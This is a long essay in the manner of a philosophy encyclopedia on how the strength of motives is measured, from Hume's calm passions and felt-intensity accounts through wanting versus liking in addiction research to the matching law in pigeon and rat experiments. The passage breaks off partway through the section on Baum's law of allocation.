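# Measuring the strength of motives by what an agent does, and the limits of that measure

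## What it means for one motive to be stronger than another

A motive is a state that disposes an agent to act for some end, such as hunger, the wish to see an old friend, or the goal of finishing a degree. The term covers what philosophers mostly call desires and what psychologists often call drives or goals. People ordinarily take motives to differ in strength, and they explain actions by the difference. In *Dimensions of Desire Strength*, Burdman imagines a woman who drives for three hours to spend a short while with a friend. The obvious explanation is that she wanted very badly to see her friend. That could refer to the desire's felt intensity, which is how it felt to her, or to its motivational strength, which is its power to get her to make the drive, whatever it felt like.

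Strength matters because an agent with several motives can seldom act on all of them at once. Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, argued that this is because the nervous system does only a few things at a time and most behaviour occupies a good part of the senses and muscles. A creature with many needs must therefore take them in turn. A new goal can wait in a queue until the current one is finished, or each recurring need can have its own slot in a fixed cycle. Some needs cannot wait, so the creature must also be able to interrupt what it is doing. Simon supposed that hunger and thirst each rise with the hours of deprivation, faster where the body stores less, and interrupt other activity once they pass a threshold. An observer who sees an animal stop eating to drink may therefore be seeing only how thirsty it is at that moment. And if goals are waiting in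 a queue, the animal acts first on the one that arrived first, which need not be the stronger.

A preference, unlike a motive, is comparative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) uses the word for one agent's ranking of one option above another, usually where the agent cannot have both. Thirst is a motive even when only water is on offer, but preferring water to hay requires two options. Several motives may also lie behind a single preference. A diner who picks the nearer restaurant over the better one may be hungry, tired or short of money, and we cannot tell which from the choice alone.

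### Hume on calm and violent passions

David Hume, in *Of the causes of the violent passions*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), gave the classic argument that a motive's strength is distinct from how it feels. "Passion" was his word for desires, aversions and emotions. He called a passion violent or calm according to whether it noticeably agitates the mind, and strong or weak according to how much it influences the will. Hume insisted that a passion can be both calm and strong. His examples of calm desires include the love of life and kindness to children, which keep people at work for decades, though few people ordinarily feel them as a disturbance. A flash of rage at another driver that leads to no action is violent but weak.

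A motive can govern a person's conduct without being felt. Hume's explanation was that once a passion has become "a settled principle of action", habit and its own force have made everything else give way, and much of the agitation came from the struggle. When two passions oppose each other, he argued, the conflict stirs up a further emotion, which the mind converts into the dominant passion, making it more violent than it would have been unopposed. Obstacles and uncertainty also make a passion more violent, while security makes it less so. Someone who gave up meat ten years ago might have struggled with the smell of a grill in the first month and felt her resolve not to eat. Now she walks past without a thought. Her motive for abstaining controls what she does more firmly than it did then, but she feels it less because nothing in her resists it any longer.

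Distance also matters, because the same good arouses a violent passion when it is near and a calm one when it is far off. Agitation can therefore change without any change in the good itself. Hume claimed only that a passion's influence on the will is not proportional to its violence. He still advised that anyone who wants to push a man into acting will usually do better to work on the violent passions, for instance by placing the object where it will excite them. Either kind of passion may prevail, depending on the person's character and present mood, and Hume called the prevalence of the calm ones "strength of mind".

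Scholars disagree about what makes a passion calm in Hume's sense. *Imperceptible Impressions and Disorder in the Soul* argues that a calm passion may well be felt, and that it differs from other passions in leaving the usual course of thought undisturbed. Whether or not this is right, agitation is a poor measure of a passion's strength. Hume wrote that calm desires are "more known by their effects than by the immediate feeling or sensation", which suggests that we should compare them by their effects.

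### The motive that prevails

The behavioural definition of strength takes up that suggestion. In its simplest form, the stronger of two motives is the one that prevails when they compete. They compete when the agent can act on one only by leaving the other aside, a situation that may be called choice competition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) has a more careful version. One desire is stronger than another if the agent is disposed to act on it rather than on the other in a situation where all else is equal, where the agent believes that a separate action would satisfy each, and where the agent believes that it cannot satisfy both. The conditions about belief are there for good reason. A guest who leaves a glass of wine untouched because he takes it for vinegar has not shown that his desire for wine is weak. The word "disposed" matters as well, since it makes strength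 a matter of what the agent would do, and two motives can differ in strength although they have never yet met in a contest. (The same entry lists rival accounts on which strength is a matter of pleasure, apparent goodness, attention or learning, each of them drawn from a different theory of what desire is.)

A single contest between motives is weak evidence of a disposition, so an observer has to record behaviour over many occasions. The simple definition then splits into several measures. The observer could record the share of time the agent gives to activities serving each motive, or how often each motive wins a contest. She could also find out how much effort, danger or loss the agent will accept to act on a motive, or disturb the agent and see how easily it drops what it is doing and whether it comes back. A motive that regularly prevails has what may be called behavioural dominance,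 but it can be dominant by one of these measures and not by another.

Persistence is the least familiar of the four as a measure of strength. Burdman argues for it with the case of professional athletes, who go on wanting to compete through years of strict diets, long training and pressure to perform. Their desire is strong in the sense that it is hard to derail. Burdman means a standing desire, a lasting disposition to have episodes of wanting, which an athlete keeps even while asleep. An occurrent desire, one that is active now, can also persist, though over minutes rather than years.

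An invented example shows how far the four can diverge. A grazing animal lives on a plain with grass all around it. To reach the nearby pool, it must cross a strip of bare ground that by midday is hot enough to hurt its feet. In a typical day it grazes for nine hours and drinks for ten minutes. Better grass grows beyond the strip, but the animal crosses only to drink and then returns. On ten mornings, after a night without food or water, its keeper releases it midway between a pile of hay and a bucket of water. It goes to the bucket first on eight of those mornings. Sometimes a dog runs by. If the animal is grazing, it lifts its head, moves off a few steps and is eating again within a minute. If it is at the pool, it bolts and does not return until evening.

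Hunger is the stronger motive when measured by share of time (540 minutes to 10) or by persistence under disturbance. Thirst is stronger when measured by how often it wins (eight times in ten) or by the hardship the animal accepts, because it walks over hot ground for water and never for grass. The four results differ because they measure different things, not because the observer made a mistake, and more weeks of watching would not make them agree. Each also depends on something besides strength. Grass takes longer to eat than water does to drink, which is one reason a long activity need not serve a strong motive. The eight wins came after a night without food or water, and a trial just after a long drink might well have gone the other way. The animal already has grass on its own side of the strip, so its refusal to cross for better grass does not show what it would endure if it were starving.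 It may bolt from the pool because it fears being caught there, in which case its quick departure is evidence about fear at least as much as about thirst.

How often animals choose a reward and how much they will work for it can rank the same two rewards in opposite orders. This happened in *Assessing reward preference using operant behavior in male and female mice* (Karlsson and Cameron, 2023). Hungry mice could press one lever for sucrose pellets or another for pellets of a balanced diet, and each pellet took one press. Every mouse took more of the balanced pellets. Separate groups of male mice then worked for only one kind of pellet, and the number of presses required rose with each reward, from one to two, four, six, nine and so on. The mice working for sucrose kept going longer and earned about two more pellets before they stopped. No mouse faced the rising requirement with both kinds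 on offer, so no individual contradicted itself. Both pellets also satisfy hunger, so strictly the comparison is between two options rather than two motives.

The measures can also agree. Monckton, van Staaveren and colleagues (2020), in *Are Turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo) Motivated to Avoid Excreta-Soiled Substrate?*, let 24 turkey hens push through a door to reach either feed or one of four kinds of floor, and loaded the door with up to 40 per cent of a hen's body weight. Every hen pushed the heaviest door for feed, but for each of the floors at least one hen did not. The hens made 88 visits to the feed and about 29 to each floor. They spent over 60 per cent of their time in the compartment when it held feed, against 20 to 25 per cent for three of the floors (for the fourth, soiled shavings, the difference from feed was not statistically reliable). Part of this agreement comes from the design,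 because on feed days the hens could eat nowhere else, whereas they always had litter to stand on at home.

### Order and distance

Even if hunger beats the wish for clean litter on every measure, we can still ask by how much. An ordinal measure gives only the order of the options, as finishing places do in a race, while a cardinal measure also compares the distances between them, as finishing times do. The turkey experiment supports ranking feed above flooring, but it cannot show how far above, because every hen pushed the heaviest door on offer for feed and nobody knows how much more weight they would have moved.

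Economists once assumed that people choose whatever yields most pleasure and that amounts of pleasure can be compared. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Vilfredo Pareto objected in the early twentieth century that nobody could measure such amounts accurately, and urged social scientists to use only the order of people's preferences. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, then showed how to use preferences among gambles to measure the gaps between options. Suppose an agent prefers water to hay and hay to nothing, and we assign water the value 1 and nothing the value 0. We offer a choice between hay for certain and a gamble that yields water with probability *p* and otherwise nothing, and adjust *p* until the agent is indifferent. The gamble is worth *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*, so hay is also worth *p*. If the agent is indifferent at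 0.7, the gap between nothing and hay and the gap between hay and water are in the ratio 7 to 3. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in degrees Celsius, so the gaps can be compared but it is meaningless to say that one option is twice as good as another. The method also requires the agent's choices among gambles to be consistent.

A measure can be cardinal for behavior without being cardinal for motive strength. The grazing animal spends 54 times as long eating as drinking, but converting that ratio of minutes into a ratio of motive strengths requires a further assumption about how time spent depends on strength.

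How precisely the strength of a motive needs to be measured depends on the purpose. People who keep animals have to decide what to provide, and *Preference and Motivation Testing* points out that conclusions about welfare require knowing how strongly an animal prefers an option, not merely that it does. Repeated choices between pairs of items can yield a ranking, while the work an animal will do for each item serves as a measure of strength, according to *Assessing Affective State in Laboratory Rodents to Promote Animal Welfare*. The NC3Rs, a British body concerned with reducing and refining the use of animals in research, describes a test of this second kind, in which mice press a switch for material to burrow in and the number of presses required goes up until they stop. Biologists who study behaviour as a product of evolution want a single scale, or "common currency", for comparing the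 benefits of feeding with those of mating or escaping predators. Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims*, warns that such a scale may describe only a pattern in an animal's choices, and that it is a separate claim that the animal's brain uses one to choose.

Trade-offs between people require still more, since a family that can take only one holiday may want to know whether one member's wish for the sea is stronger than another's for the mountains. Williams defends such comparisons against an influential group of philosophers and economists who hold that they make no sense. A person deciding how to spend a free evening may also need to compare the strength of their own desires. In *The Verdictive Organization of Desire*, Baker takes the question "What do I want to do?" to be about which of one's desires is strongest. Baker observes that both motivational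 force and felt intensity seem to bear on the answer, and that explaining strength in terms of the two leaves much of what we want indeterminate.

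## The view that the stronger motive is the one felt more intensely

Baker counts felt intensity as one part of a desire's strength. On a simpler view, strength is nothing more than felt intensity, so the stronger of two desires is the one that feels more intense while the agent has it. Burdman calls this the phenomenological account, from the philosophers' term for what an experience is like. Its best examples are bodily desires. When people try to think of a strong desire, they will probably think of a smoker's craving or hunger after a day without food, and a sense of urgency stands out in both. Feelings also come in degrees, as strength does. A hiker may be faintly thirsty at noon and hardly able to think of anything but water by three o'clock, and most of us would say that she wants a drink more at three.

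People also seem to learn what they want from how they feel. Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, gives the example of another glass of wine. To find out whether a guest wants one, a host has to ask her or watch what she does, but the guest need only imagine drinking it and notice whether the thought pleases her. If her desire were only a tendency to act, she would apparently have to infer it from evidence, much as the host does. Smithies concludes that when the desire is active, the feeling is the desire itself rather than a symptom of it.

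Another attraction of the account is that it keeps strength separate from the behaviour it should explain. *Dimensions of Desire* (2008), a post on a philosophy blog, discusses the thesis that people always act on their strongest desires. If "strongest" means having the most effect on behaviour in the end, the thesis is trivial, and we cannot tell how strong someone's desires are until they have acted. The thesis makes a real claim about people if "strongest" means "most intensely felt", but the post rejects that claim because people sometimes resist what tempts them most.

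### Strong desires with little feeling

In one of the three cases Burdman uses to test the account, someone crosses the street to buy groceries. Her desire to cross helps to explain why she does, but wanting to cross a street probably doesn't feel like anything. A defender of the account has to say that wanting to cross involves at least a faint feeling, or deny that she has the desire. The case is less damaging than it looks, because she wants to cross only as a means to getting the groceries, and Burdman elsewhere sets aside desires for mere means. A defender could do the same and look for the feeling in her desire for dinner.

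In another case, which Burdman adapts from the philosopher Alfred Mele, a psychiatrist is attracted to one of her patients. She believes that acting on the attraction would be wrong and might damage her career. We can easily imagine that the attraction is the most vivid thing in her mind but that her desires to do right and to keep her career are stronger. Presumably we call them stronger because we expect her to act on them. A defender of the felt view could insist that the attraction is the stronger desire and that her will overrides it. The case shows that felt intensity is a poor guide to what she will do, but it refutes the felt view only if a desire's strength is supposed to explain what people do.

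The remaining case involves a single desire, so there is no conflict between desires for the will to override. A father wants to see his daughter again more than almost anything else. He is confident that he will, and he hardly notices the desire while he works on a paper. If he came to believe that he might never see her again, he would be desperate and unable to concentrate. On the phenomenological account, his desire would then be far stronger. It seems more accurate to say that he wanted to see her just as much all along and that only his beliefs changed, which is close to Hume's view of security and uncertainty.

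### Pleasure and distress at the outcome

The case of the daughter suggests that a motive's strength may instead depend on how pleased the agent would be to get what he wants, or how distressed to learn that he will not. Burdman credits this suggestion to Lloyd Humberstone (1990) and its underlying idea to Galen Strawson (1994), who connected desire with being pleased or unhappy about how things turn out rather than with action. Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures rooted to the ground who care a great deal about the local weather but have neither the ability nor the disposition to act. If they can still long for sunshine, a desire can be strong without having any power to produce behaviour.

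This second version handles Burdman's cases better. The parent's wish is strong even on a quiet afternoon, because losing his daughter would devastate him. The psychiatrist might be far more upset by losing her career than by missing an affair. This version also explains how people can be surprised by their own wants. Someone who tells himself that he does not care about a promotion may learn from his joy at getting it that he cared very much.

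But joy at an outcome depends on more than how strongly a person wanted it. Someone who has been certain of the promotion for months may feel little when the letter comes. Burdman also describes a depressed friend who still wants you to do well at work but cannot feel any real joy when you tell her about your promotion. Smithies's reply to such cases is that depression masks the disposition to feel pleasure without removing it, just as a glass packed in foam is still fragile even though it will not break when dropped. But Smithies admits that it is hard to explain in more basic terms how masking a disposition differs from eliminating it. Anyone who measures desires this way faces the same difficulty in practice, since the friend's flat response could mean either that she cares little or that her illness has blocked the feeling.

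Smithies thinks that the second version needs repair for a different reason. Charlotte would like to watch an obscure sport again, but only while she is unsure whether she will ever get the chance. If she learns either that she will or that she won't, she loses interest. So she has a desire but no disposition to feel pleased when she believes that it will be satisfied. She does, however, enjoy imagining the game. Smithies therefore defines a desire's strength by how much pleasure the agent is disposed to feel in what she imagines, and quotes John Stuart Mill, who held that we desire things only "in proportion as the idea of it is pleasant".

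Daydreams seem to be a problem for this view. Smithies considers a man who enjoys fantasizing about leaving his job and family to live alone in the woods, and replies that the man has some desire to go but a much stronger desire to stay. Yet the man may well take more delight in imagining the woods than in imagining another ordinary week at home. Smithies's definition also covers displeasure at imagining that a desire is frustrated, so the man's horror at the thought of losing his family can count towards the strength of his desire to stay. But to show that this desire is the stronger one, we then have to compare the intensity of his horror with that of his delight.

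### Craving and expectation

Burdman cites an experiment by Juliano and Brandon (1998) in which smokers reported more craving when they believed they would soon have an opportunity to smoke. Burdman takes the change to reflect the smokers' expectation, not the strength of their desire. The same thing seems to happen outside the laboratory. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reports that flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving for most of a long flight and start to feel it only as landing approaches.

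Later results are less consistent. *The Effects of Smoking Availability and Environmental Smoking Cues on Smoking Motivation* compared smokers who expected to be able to smoke after 20 minutes, three hours or 24 hours. The length of the wait had no overall effect on their urge to smoke, although those facing 24 hours reported worse moods and more withdrawal symptoms. *Reactivity to Alcohol Cues* found the opposite effect in 134 heavy drinkers. The experimenters exposed them to either alcohol or neutral cues and told them that alcohol either would or would not be available. Those who encountered the alcohol cues and expected no drink reported a greater urge. The researchers related this to Stephen Tiffany's 1990 theory that people feel an urge when something obstructs a habit of drug use that would otherwise run automatically.

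So a belief about availability can raise craving, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the drug and the situation. This is a problem for anyone who wants to read the strength of a motive directly from craving. It does not quite establish Burdman's conclusion, because a cigarette within reach might strengthen the motive to smoke as well as the craving. Craving ratings alone cannot show whether it does. An experimenter would also have to measure, for example, how much money the smokers would give up for a cigarette under each instruction. If that amount stayed the same while craving rose, the feeling would have intensified without the motive becoming stronger.

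### Wanting without liking

Robinson and Berridge have argued for three decades that pleasure and motivation depend on different processes in the brain. By "liking" they mean the pleasure of a reward when it comes. By "wanting" they mean the pull that a reward or a reminder of it has on attention and behaviour, which they also call incentive salience. They put "wanting" in quotation marks because the word does not have its everyday meaning here. According to a passage quoted in *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder*, "wanting" need not involve a conscious goal.

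In the 1980s most researchers believed that the brain chemical dopamine produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. Berridge and colleagues tested this by watching rats' faces. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human infants do. The researchers injected a toxin that destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in two brain regions important for reward. Afterwards the rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. But when the researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths, the rats licked their lips as usual, so they still "liked" sugar even though they would do nothing to get it. The rats could also learn to dislike the taste, and then they gaped at it, which showed that their reactions were not just left over from before the injury.

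A rat's face is only indirect evidence of what the rat feels. People can report their feelings, and Robinson and Berridge cite patients with Parkinson's disease, an illness that depletes dopamine. These patients gave normal ratings of how much they liked sugar and milkshakes, even when they were apathetic about getting them.

An animal can also "want" something without liking it. A rat normally avoids an electrified rod after one or two shocks. When experimenters stimulated a brain region called the amygdala during a rat's encounters with the rod, the rat kept returning to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the stimulation made the rats "want" something that only hurt them. They explain addiction similarly. In vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system overreact to drugs and reminders of them, so "wanting" grows while pleasure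 stays level or declines. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more over time, although their liking for it remained high and stable.

These findings count mainly against the second version of the felt view, since they separate motivation from the pleasure of getting the reward. They are less of a problem for the original version, because a person could intensely crave a drug that gives little pleasure. An experiment with cocaine users is more troubling for that version. The users could press one button for cocaine or another for a different dose or for salt water. On one day the choice was between salt water and a dose of cocaine too small to produce any feeling or any detectable effect on the heart. The users said that both buttons were worthless and often insisted that they had tried them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button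 more. Robinson and Berridge regard this as "wanting" without any conscious desire for the thing chosen. It may not have been a desire at all, since the preference could be a habit that the drug had reinforced. In either case, something made the users choose cocaine, and they could not have discovered it by examining how they felt.

Philosophers disagree about what the experiments show. *On Strength of Desires*, an abstract for a meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, uses the separation of wanting and liking to reject the theory that desires are dispositions toward pleasant states. It proposes instead that a desire is strong to the extent that it can direct attention. Smithies denies that the findings threaten the hedonic theory. Rats with extra dopamine run faster towards sugary food but don't lick their lips any more often when they eat it. Smithies argues that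 unless the rats take pleasure in imagining the food, they are motivated to get it but do not desire it. Smithies compares them to a man in an example by Warren Quinn, who turns on every radio he sees that is off but has no interest in hearing anything. This tendency gives the man no reason to turn radios on, and Smithies thinks that a real desire would.

Perhaps this is right about the word "desire". But Quinn's man has a motive, whether or not it counts as a desire. If he walked across town to turn on a radio, we would want to know how strong that motive was, and we could not learn this from how much pleasure he takes in radios. Smithies protects the hedonic theory from the experiments by separating desire from motivation, but this means giving up on using the theory to measure the strength of motives in general.

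### Feeling as evidence

A defender of felt intensity can make the weaker claim that it is evidence of a motive's strength. Research on addiction gives this claim good support. Robinson and Berridge cite a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, in which each one-unit increase in measures of craving and exposure to drug cues went with more than double the odds of later drug use and relapse. The evidence is imperfect, since people sometimes take drugs or relapse without any strong craving, and it is easy to misread. A flight attendant's calm in mid-flight is a poor guide to whether she will light a cigarette after landing, so comparing her rating with that of a smoker standing outside a tobacconist's would be a mistake. Even in the same situation, two people may use a rating scale differently. Burdman notes that craving questionnaires often leave people to decide for themselves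 what makes a craving strong, and that average ratings seldom come near the top of the scale even among people with addictions.

One can also hold, as Burdman does, that felt intensity is one of several kinds of strength. The psychiatrist's attraction would then be stronger in feeling and her ambition stronger in its effect on what she does, and the two facts would be compatible. This distinction is enough for many purposes. We can ask about motivation to predict whether she will keep her job, and about feeling to learn how hard her week has been. The distinction is less helpful to the psychiatrist if she asks what she wants most.

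### What an agent wants most

Baker takes that question seriously because people often start with it when deciding what to do. The natural answer is that one desire is stronger than another if it both motivates more and feels more intense, but this leaves open the cases where it does only one of these. Humberstone described a kind of laziness in which a desire moves a person much less than its felt intensity would suggest. Conversely, a tired person may keep checking her email although it brings her no satisfaction.

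Baker objects to letting feeling alone settle which motive is stronger. In Baker's example, two people would be equally happy to find their offices clean, but only one has any motivation to clean. That person seems to want a clean office more, so motivation must count for something. If the other person then goes out in the rain for a cup of coffee she will barely enjoy, Baker has no clear intuition about whether she wants the coffee more or less than the clean office, and suggests that there is no common scale on which motivation and feeling can be added together.

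Suppose the clean office scores 8 for feeling and 1 for motivation, and the coffee scores 2 and 6. The office scores higher if we add the two numbers, 9 to 8, but the coffee scores higher if we count motivation twice, 14 to 10. Nothing about the woman's psychology seems to show which weighting is correct.

Motivation and feeling are each hard to pin down on their own. Advertisements may make someone keen to buy a CD that she will want to return once she stops seeing them. Feelings change with mood and attention, and they come in what Baker calls different "flavors". The pride of finishing a first marathon is clearly more intense than the mild pleasure of a mediocre sitcom. But it is hard to know what it would mean to be exactly as proud of the marathon as one is pleased by the chance to watch television. Baker infers that when two different kinds of feeling are close in intensity, there is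 often no fact about which is greater. This matters because it is almost certain to happen in choices about careers or children, the very choices that lead people to ask what they want.

Baker's solution is that a person's judgment about what she wants most can help make itself true. Baker compares this judgment to a legal verdict. Suppose a law bans vehicles from a park but does not settle whether skateboards count, and a judge rules that they do. The judge may intend only to report the existing law, but the ruling becomes law because police and lawyers now act on it. Similarly, a woman who cannot decide between two careers may come to believe that she wants to teach more than she wants to practise law. This feels to her like a discovery, but because she believes it, she makes plans to teach and uses her willpower to resist the temptation to give them up. She becomes disposed to choose teaching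 in a wide range of situations, and that disposition is part of wanting it more.

The agent can still be wrong, because her judgment is false if it fails to move her. Even if it does move her, it may not change her feelings. Baker therefore claims only that such judgments reduce the indeterminacy. It is also unclear how the agent could reach such a judgment if she knew there was no fact to find, since her evidence would not favour either answer. Baker replies that she would have to form the belief irrationally, which people can do.

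If Baker is right, asking people which of two things they want more can affect how they later choose between them, so a researcher who interviews subjects before testing their behaviour may change what she is trying to measure. The remedy is also available only to agents with beliefs about their own desires. A rat that cannot form such beliefs cannot resolve a conflict between what it feels and what moves it by judging which thing it wants more.

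## The view that strength is the share of time an activity takes

Behaviour analysts, the psychologists who carry on B. F. Skinner's study of how behaviour depends on its consequences, have built a measure on the time an animal spends on each activity. We can record this even for a rat, which cannot tell us what it wants. Few people would dispute their premises that every activity takes time and that a living animal is always doing something, if resting and sleeping count. An animal's activities therefore fill all its time, and more time on one means less for the others. *Time Allocation, Induction, and Matching Theory* (Baum, 2026) gives the example of someone who works longer and so has less time for family or sleep.

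On this view, all of an agent's activities compete for its time, even if the agent never faces a choice between any two of them. Over a whole day or experimental session, this competition determines how the agent divides its time among them. It then seems natural to measure how strongly an agent is motivated to do something by the share of its time it spends doing it.

Behaviour analysts rarely describe an activity's share of time as the strength of a motive. They talk about activities rather than motives, and Baum wants to do without hidden variables such as the "strength" of a response. Anyone who uses the share to measure a motive's strength must also assume that the activity serves only that motive.

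### Pigeons at two keys

The best-known evidence that behaviour divides up in an orderly way comes from an experiment with three hungry pigeons, reported in *Relative and Absolute Strength of Response as a Function of Frequency of Reinforcement* (Herrnstein, 1961). Herrnstein put each bird in a chamber with a red key on the left and a white key on the right. A peck occasionally gave the bird four seconds' access to grain. Each key had its own variable-interval schedule, in which a timer made food available after an interval that varied around a set average, and the food stayed available until the bird next pecked that key. Pecking faster therefore brought hardly any more food, and a bird that visited both keys regularly could divide its pecks in many ways without much changing what it earned from each.

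Herrnstein varied the two averages but kept the total at 40 rewards an hour. In one condition both keys had an average interval of 3 minutes. In others the averages were 2.25 and 4.5 minutes, or 1.8 and 9, and in the most extreme case one key paid every 1.5 minutes and the other never did. The birds spent dozens of sessions on each pair of schedules. Over the last five, the share of pecks at the left key was never more than about 8 percentage points from the share of rewards that came from it. This is the matching law:

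*B*₁ / (*B*₁ + *B*₂) = *R*₁ / (*R*₁ + *R*₂)

Here *B* is the amount of behaviour given to each option and *R* is the number of rewards received from it. A key that supplies two thirds of the food gets about two thirds of the pecks. Researchers have since found the same pattern in many species, and *The active time model of concurrent choice* (2024) mentions that a generalised version fits the foraging of pied wagtails in the wild.

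The close match depended on a rule that no peck could produce food for 1.5 seconds after a bird changed keys. Two of the birds also worked without this delay while the left key supplied about 66 per cent of the rewards, and they gave it only 50 and 56 per cent of their pecks. Herrnstein attributed this to the first peck after a change sometimes bringing food, which rewarded the birds for going back and forth. He suspected that a longer delay might push the share of pecks beyond matching. So the delay could change the share of pecks by ten points or more, even though the birds were just as hungry and the food was divided as before.

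Herrnstein thought the rate of pecking measured the strength of the response, and that this strength was proportional to how often pecking produced food. If pecks equal some constant times rewards on each key, the constant cancels out and matching follows, so the birds would not need to compare the keys. But he saw that this conflicted with earlier experiments in which animals had only one key or lever. In those, the rate of responding rose with the rate of reward but not in proportion to it.

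He later proposed that pecking has competition even when there is only one key, since a pigeon can always groom or wander about instead. As McDowell (1982) explains, the rate of pecking is then *k* × *R* / (*R* + *R*ₑ), where *k* is the fastest the bird can peck, *R* is the reward it gets from pecking, and *R*ₑ is the reward it gets from everything else. Suppose a bird can peck at most 100 times a minute and pecking earns 40 rewards an hour. If everything else is worth 10 rewards an hour, it will peck 80 times a minute. If everything else is worth 40, it will peck 50 times a minute. The bird's hunger and the food it earns by pecking are the same in both cases. An animal in a bare cage may therefore spend hours on an activity mainly because there is little else to do.

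### Time in place of pecks

Much of what animals do, unlike pecking, does not come in countable units. Baum and Rachlin (1969), in *Choice as Time Allocation*, gave pigeons food simply for standing on one side or the other of a chamber, with a separate variable-interval schedule for each side. The ratio of time on the left to time on the right was proportional to the ratio of rewards from the two sides, but the constant of proportionality was below one for every pigeon. Each pigeon therefore spent a smaller share of its time on the left than the share of its food it got there. If the constant were 0.8, for instance, a left side that gave food twice as often would get 1.6 times as much time as the right, or 62 per cent of the total instead of 67.

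Baum and Rachlin suggested that the ratio of the times spent in two activities equals the ratio of the activities' "values":

*T*₁ / *T*₂ = *V*₁ / *V*₂

The value of an activity is the product of several features of the reward it brings, such as its rate and its amount. If the left side gives rewards twice as often as the right but in portions half the size, the two values are equal, and an unbiased bird should spend equal time on each. The psychologist David Premack had already measured an activity's value by the time an animal freely spends on it. Under Baum and Rachlin's proposal, an experimenter can first calculate the value from the rewards and then check it against the time spent.

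Time also gives different activities a common unit. Baum (2012), in *Mathematics and Theory in Behavior Analysis*, points out that a rate of responding can be converted to a share of time if we multiply the number of responses by how long each one takes and divide by the length of the session. Baum's 2026 chapter includes a pigeon that got food by pecking a key in one situation and pressing a treadle in another. The estimated maximum was 59.1 for pecks and 23.9 for presses, so a press took about as long as two and a half pecks. If a bird like this pecked 25 times and pressed 10 times, it would have divided its time about equally, and we would be wrong to conclude from the raw counts that it preferred pecking.

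Value in this sense is still not the strength of a motive, partly because it also reflects how demanding the activity is. *Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage* (2020) uses a model of rats that divide their time between working for electrical stimulation of the brain and "leisure", which includes grooming, exploring and resting. In the model, rats spend a larger share of their time working when the stimulation is more beneficial, and a smaller share when it takes more effort or time to earn. A rat that works for half the session may be working for a weak reward that is easy to earn or a strong one that is hard to earn. To find out which, an experimenter has to vary the strength of the reward separately from the effort and time needed to earn it.

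### Bias and undermatching

Strict matching turned out to be a special case. In 1974 Baum proposed a more general equation, now called the generalised matching law:

*B*₁ / *B*₂ = *b* × (*R*₁ / *R*₂)ˢ

The constant *b* is bias, a steady tendency to favour one option for reasons other than how often it yields a reward. Baum and Rachlin's pigeons were biased towards the right. The exponent *s* is sensitivity, or how sharply the division of behaviour responds to a difference in reward. If both equal 1, the equation reduces to strict matching. When *s* is below 1, the animal undermatches, meaning it divides its behaviour more evenly than the rewards are divided.

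Suppose one side gives rewards three times as often as the other, sensitivity is 0.8 and there is no bias. The ratio of behaviour is 3 to the power 0.8, or about 2.41, so the side that rewards more often gets 2.41 / 3.41, or about 71 per cent, of the behaviour. Strict matching would give it 75 per cent. If it rewards nine times as often, it gets about 85 per cent rather than 90. These figures are realistic because *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions* (2026) puts typical sensitivity in animal experiments at about 0.8.

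In 1974 Baum called the reasons for undermatching obscure, though there was some evidence that animals match better when they can more easily tell the options apart. Baum, Schwendiman and Bell (1999), in *Choice, Contingency Discrimination, and Foraging Theory*, explained it differently after looking at individual visits. Their subjects visited the leaner side too often, in brief visits of roughly constant length. When the researchers compared the rich side with the lean side, regardless of which was on the left, sensitivity was close to 1, with a bias towards the lean side. Undermatching appeared only when they fitted one line to left against right.

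The two patterns could easily be mistaken for each other. Suppose an animal's sensitivity is exactly 1, but its ratio of behaviour, richer side to leaner, is always 0.8 times what matching requires. When rewards are 3 to 1, its behaviour is split 2.4 to 1, so the richer side again gets 71 per cent. The predictions separate only at more extreme ratios, and even at 9 to 1 they are about 88 per cent for this animal and 85 per cent for one with low sensitivity. The difference matters for the study of motives because an animal with low sensitivity responds weakly to a difference in reward, while one that keeps checking the lean side may respond to the difference in full and have some further reason for looking, perhaps that the lean side could improve.

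A low exponent can even come from the schedule. In a ratio schedule, food depends on the number of responses, not on the passage of time. Baum's chapter describes rats that chose between two levers, each with its own chance that a press would produce food. The ratio of the rats' presses roughly matched the ratio of these chances. If one lever produces food on one press in 10 and the other on one in 40, and a rat presses them in the ratio 4 to 1, the first lever yields 16 times as much food. The rat's presses then match the chances of food perfectly, but its sensitivity to the food it receives is only 0.5, since 4 is the square root of 16. Baum admits that one cannot tell from the exponent alone whether a rat is matching probabilities or strongly undermatching the food.

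### Baum's law of allocation

Most matching experiments offer the same kind of reward on both sides. A pigeon that can get grain from either key has one motive and two places to act on it. How it divides its pecks may tell us a lot about the two keys, but it doesn't tell us whether hunger is stronger than thirst or fear. Baum's law of allocation is more ambitious, because it covers everything the animal does:

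*T*ⱼ / Σ*T* = *V*ⱼ / Σ*V*

Activity *j* takes a share of time equal to its share of the total *V*, where *V* is now an activity's "competitive weight". *Behavior, Process, and Evolution in the Multiscale Molar Paradigm* (2026) defines this as the activity's ability to compete with others. If an animal does three things with weights 6, 3 and 1, they take 60, 30 and 10 per cent of its time. If the second weight doubles to 6, the shares become 46, 46 and 8 per cent. The first activity loses almost a quarter of its time although its weight hasn't changed.

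Baum thinks that an activity gets its weight from events that affect survival and reproduction, such as finding food or meeting a predator. These events "induce" activities, by which he means that they bring them about. Some of the induced activities produce the event and others don't. A rat that receives a small pellet every 30 seconds will drink early in the interval, run in a wheel in the middle and nose around the food hopper towards the end. Each activity's weight follows a power function:

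*V* = *c* × *x*ˢ

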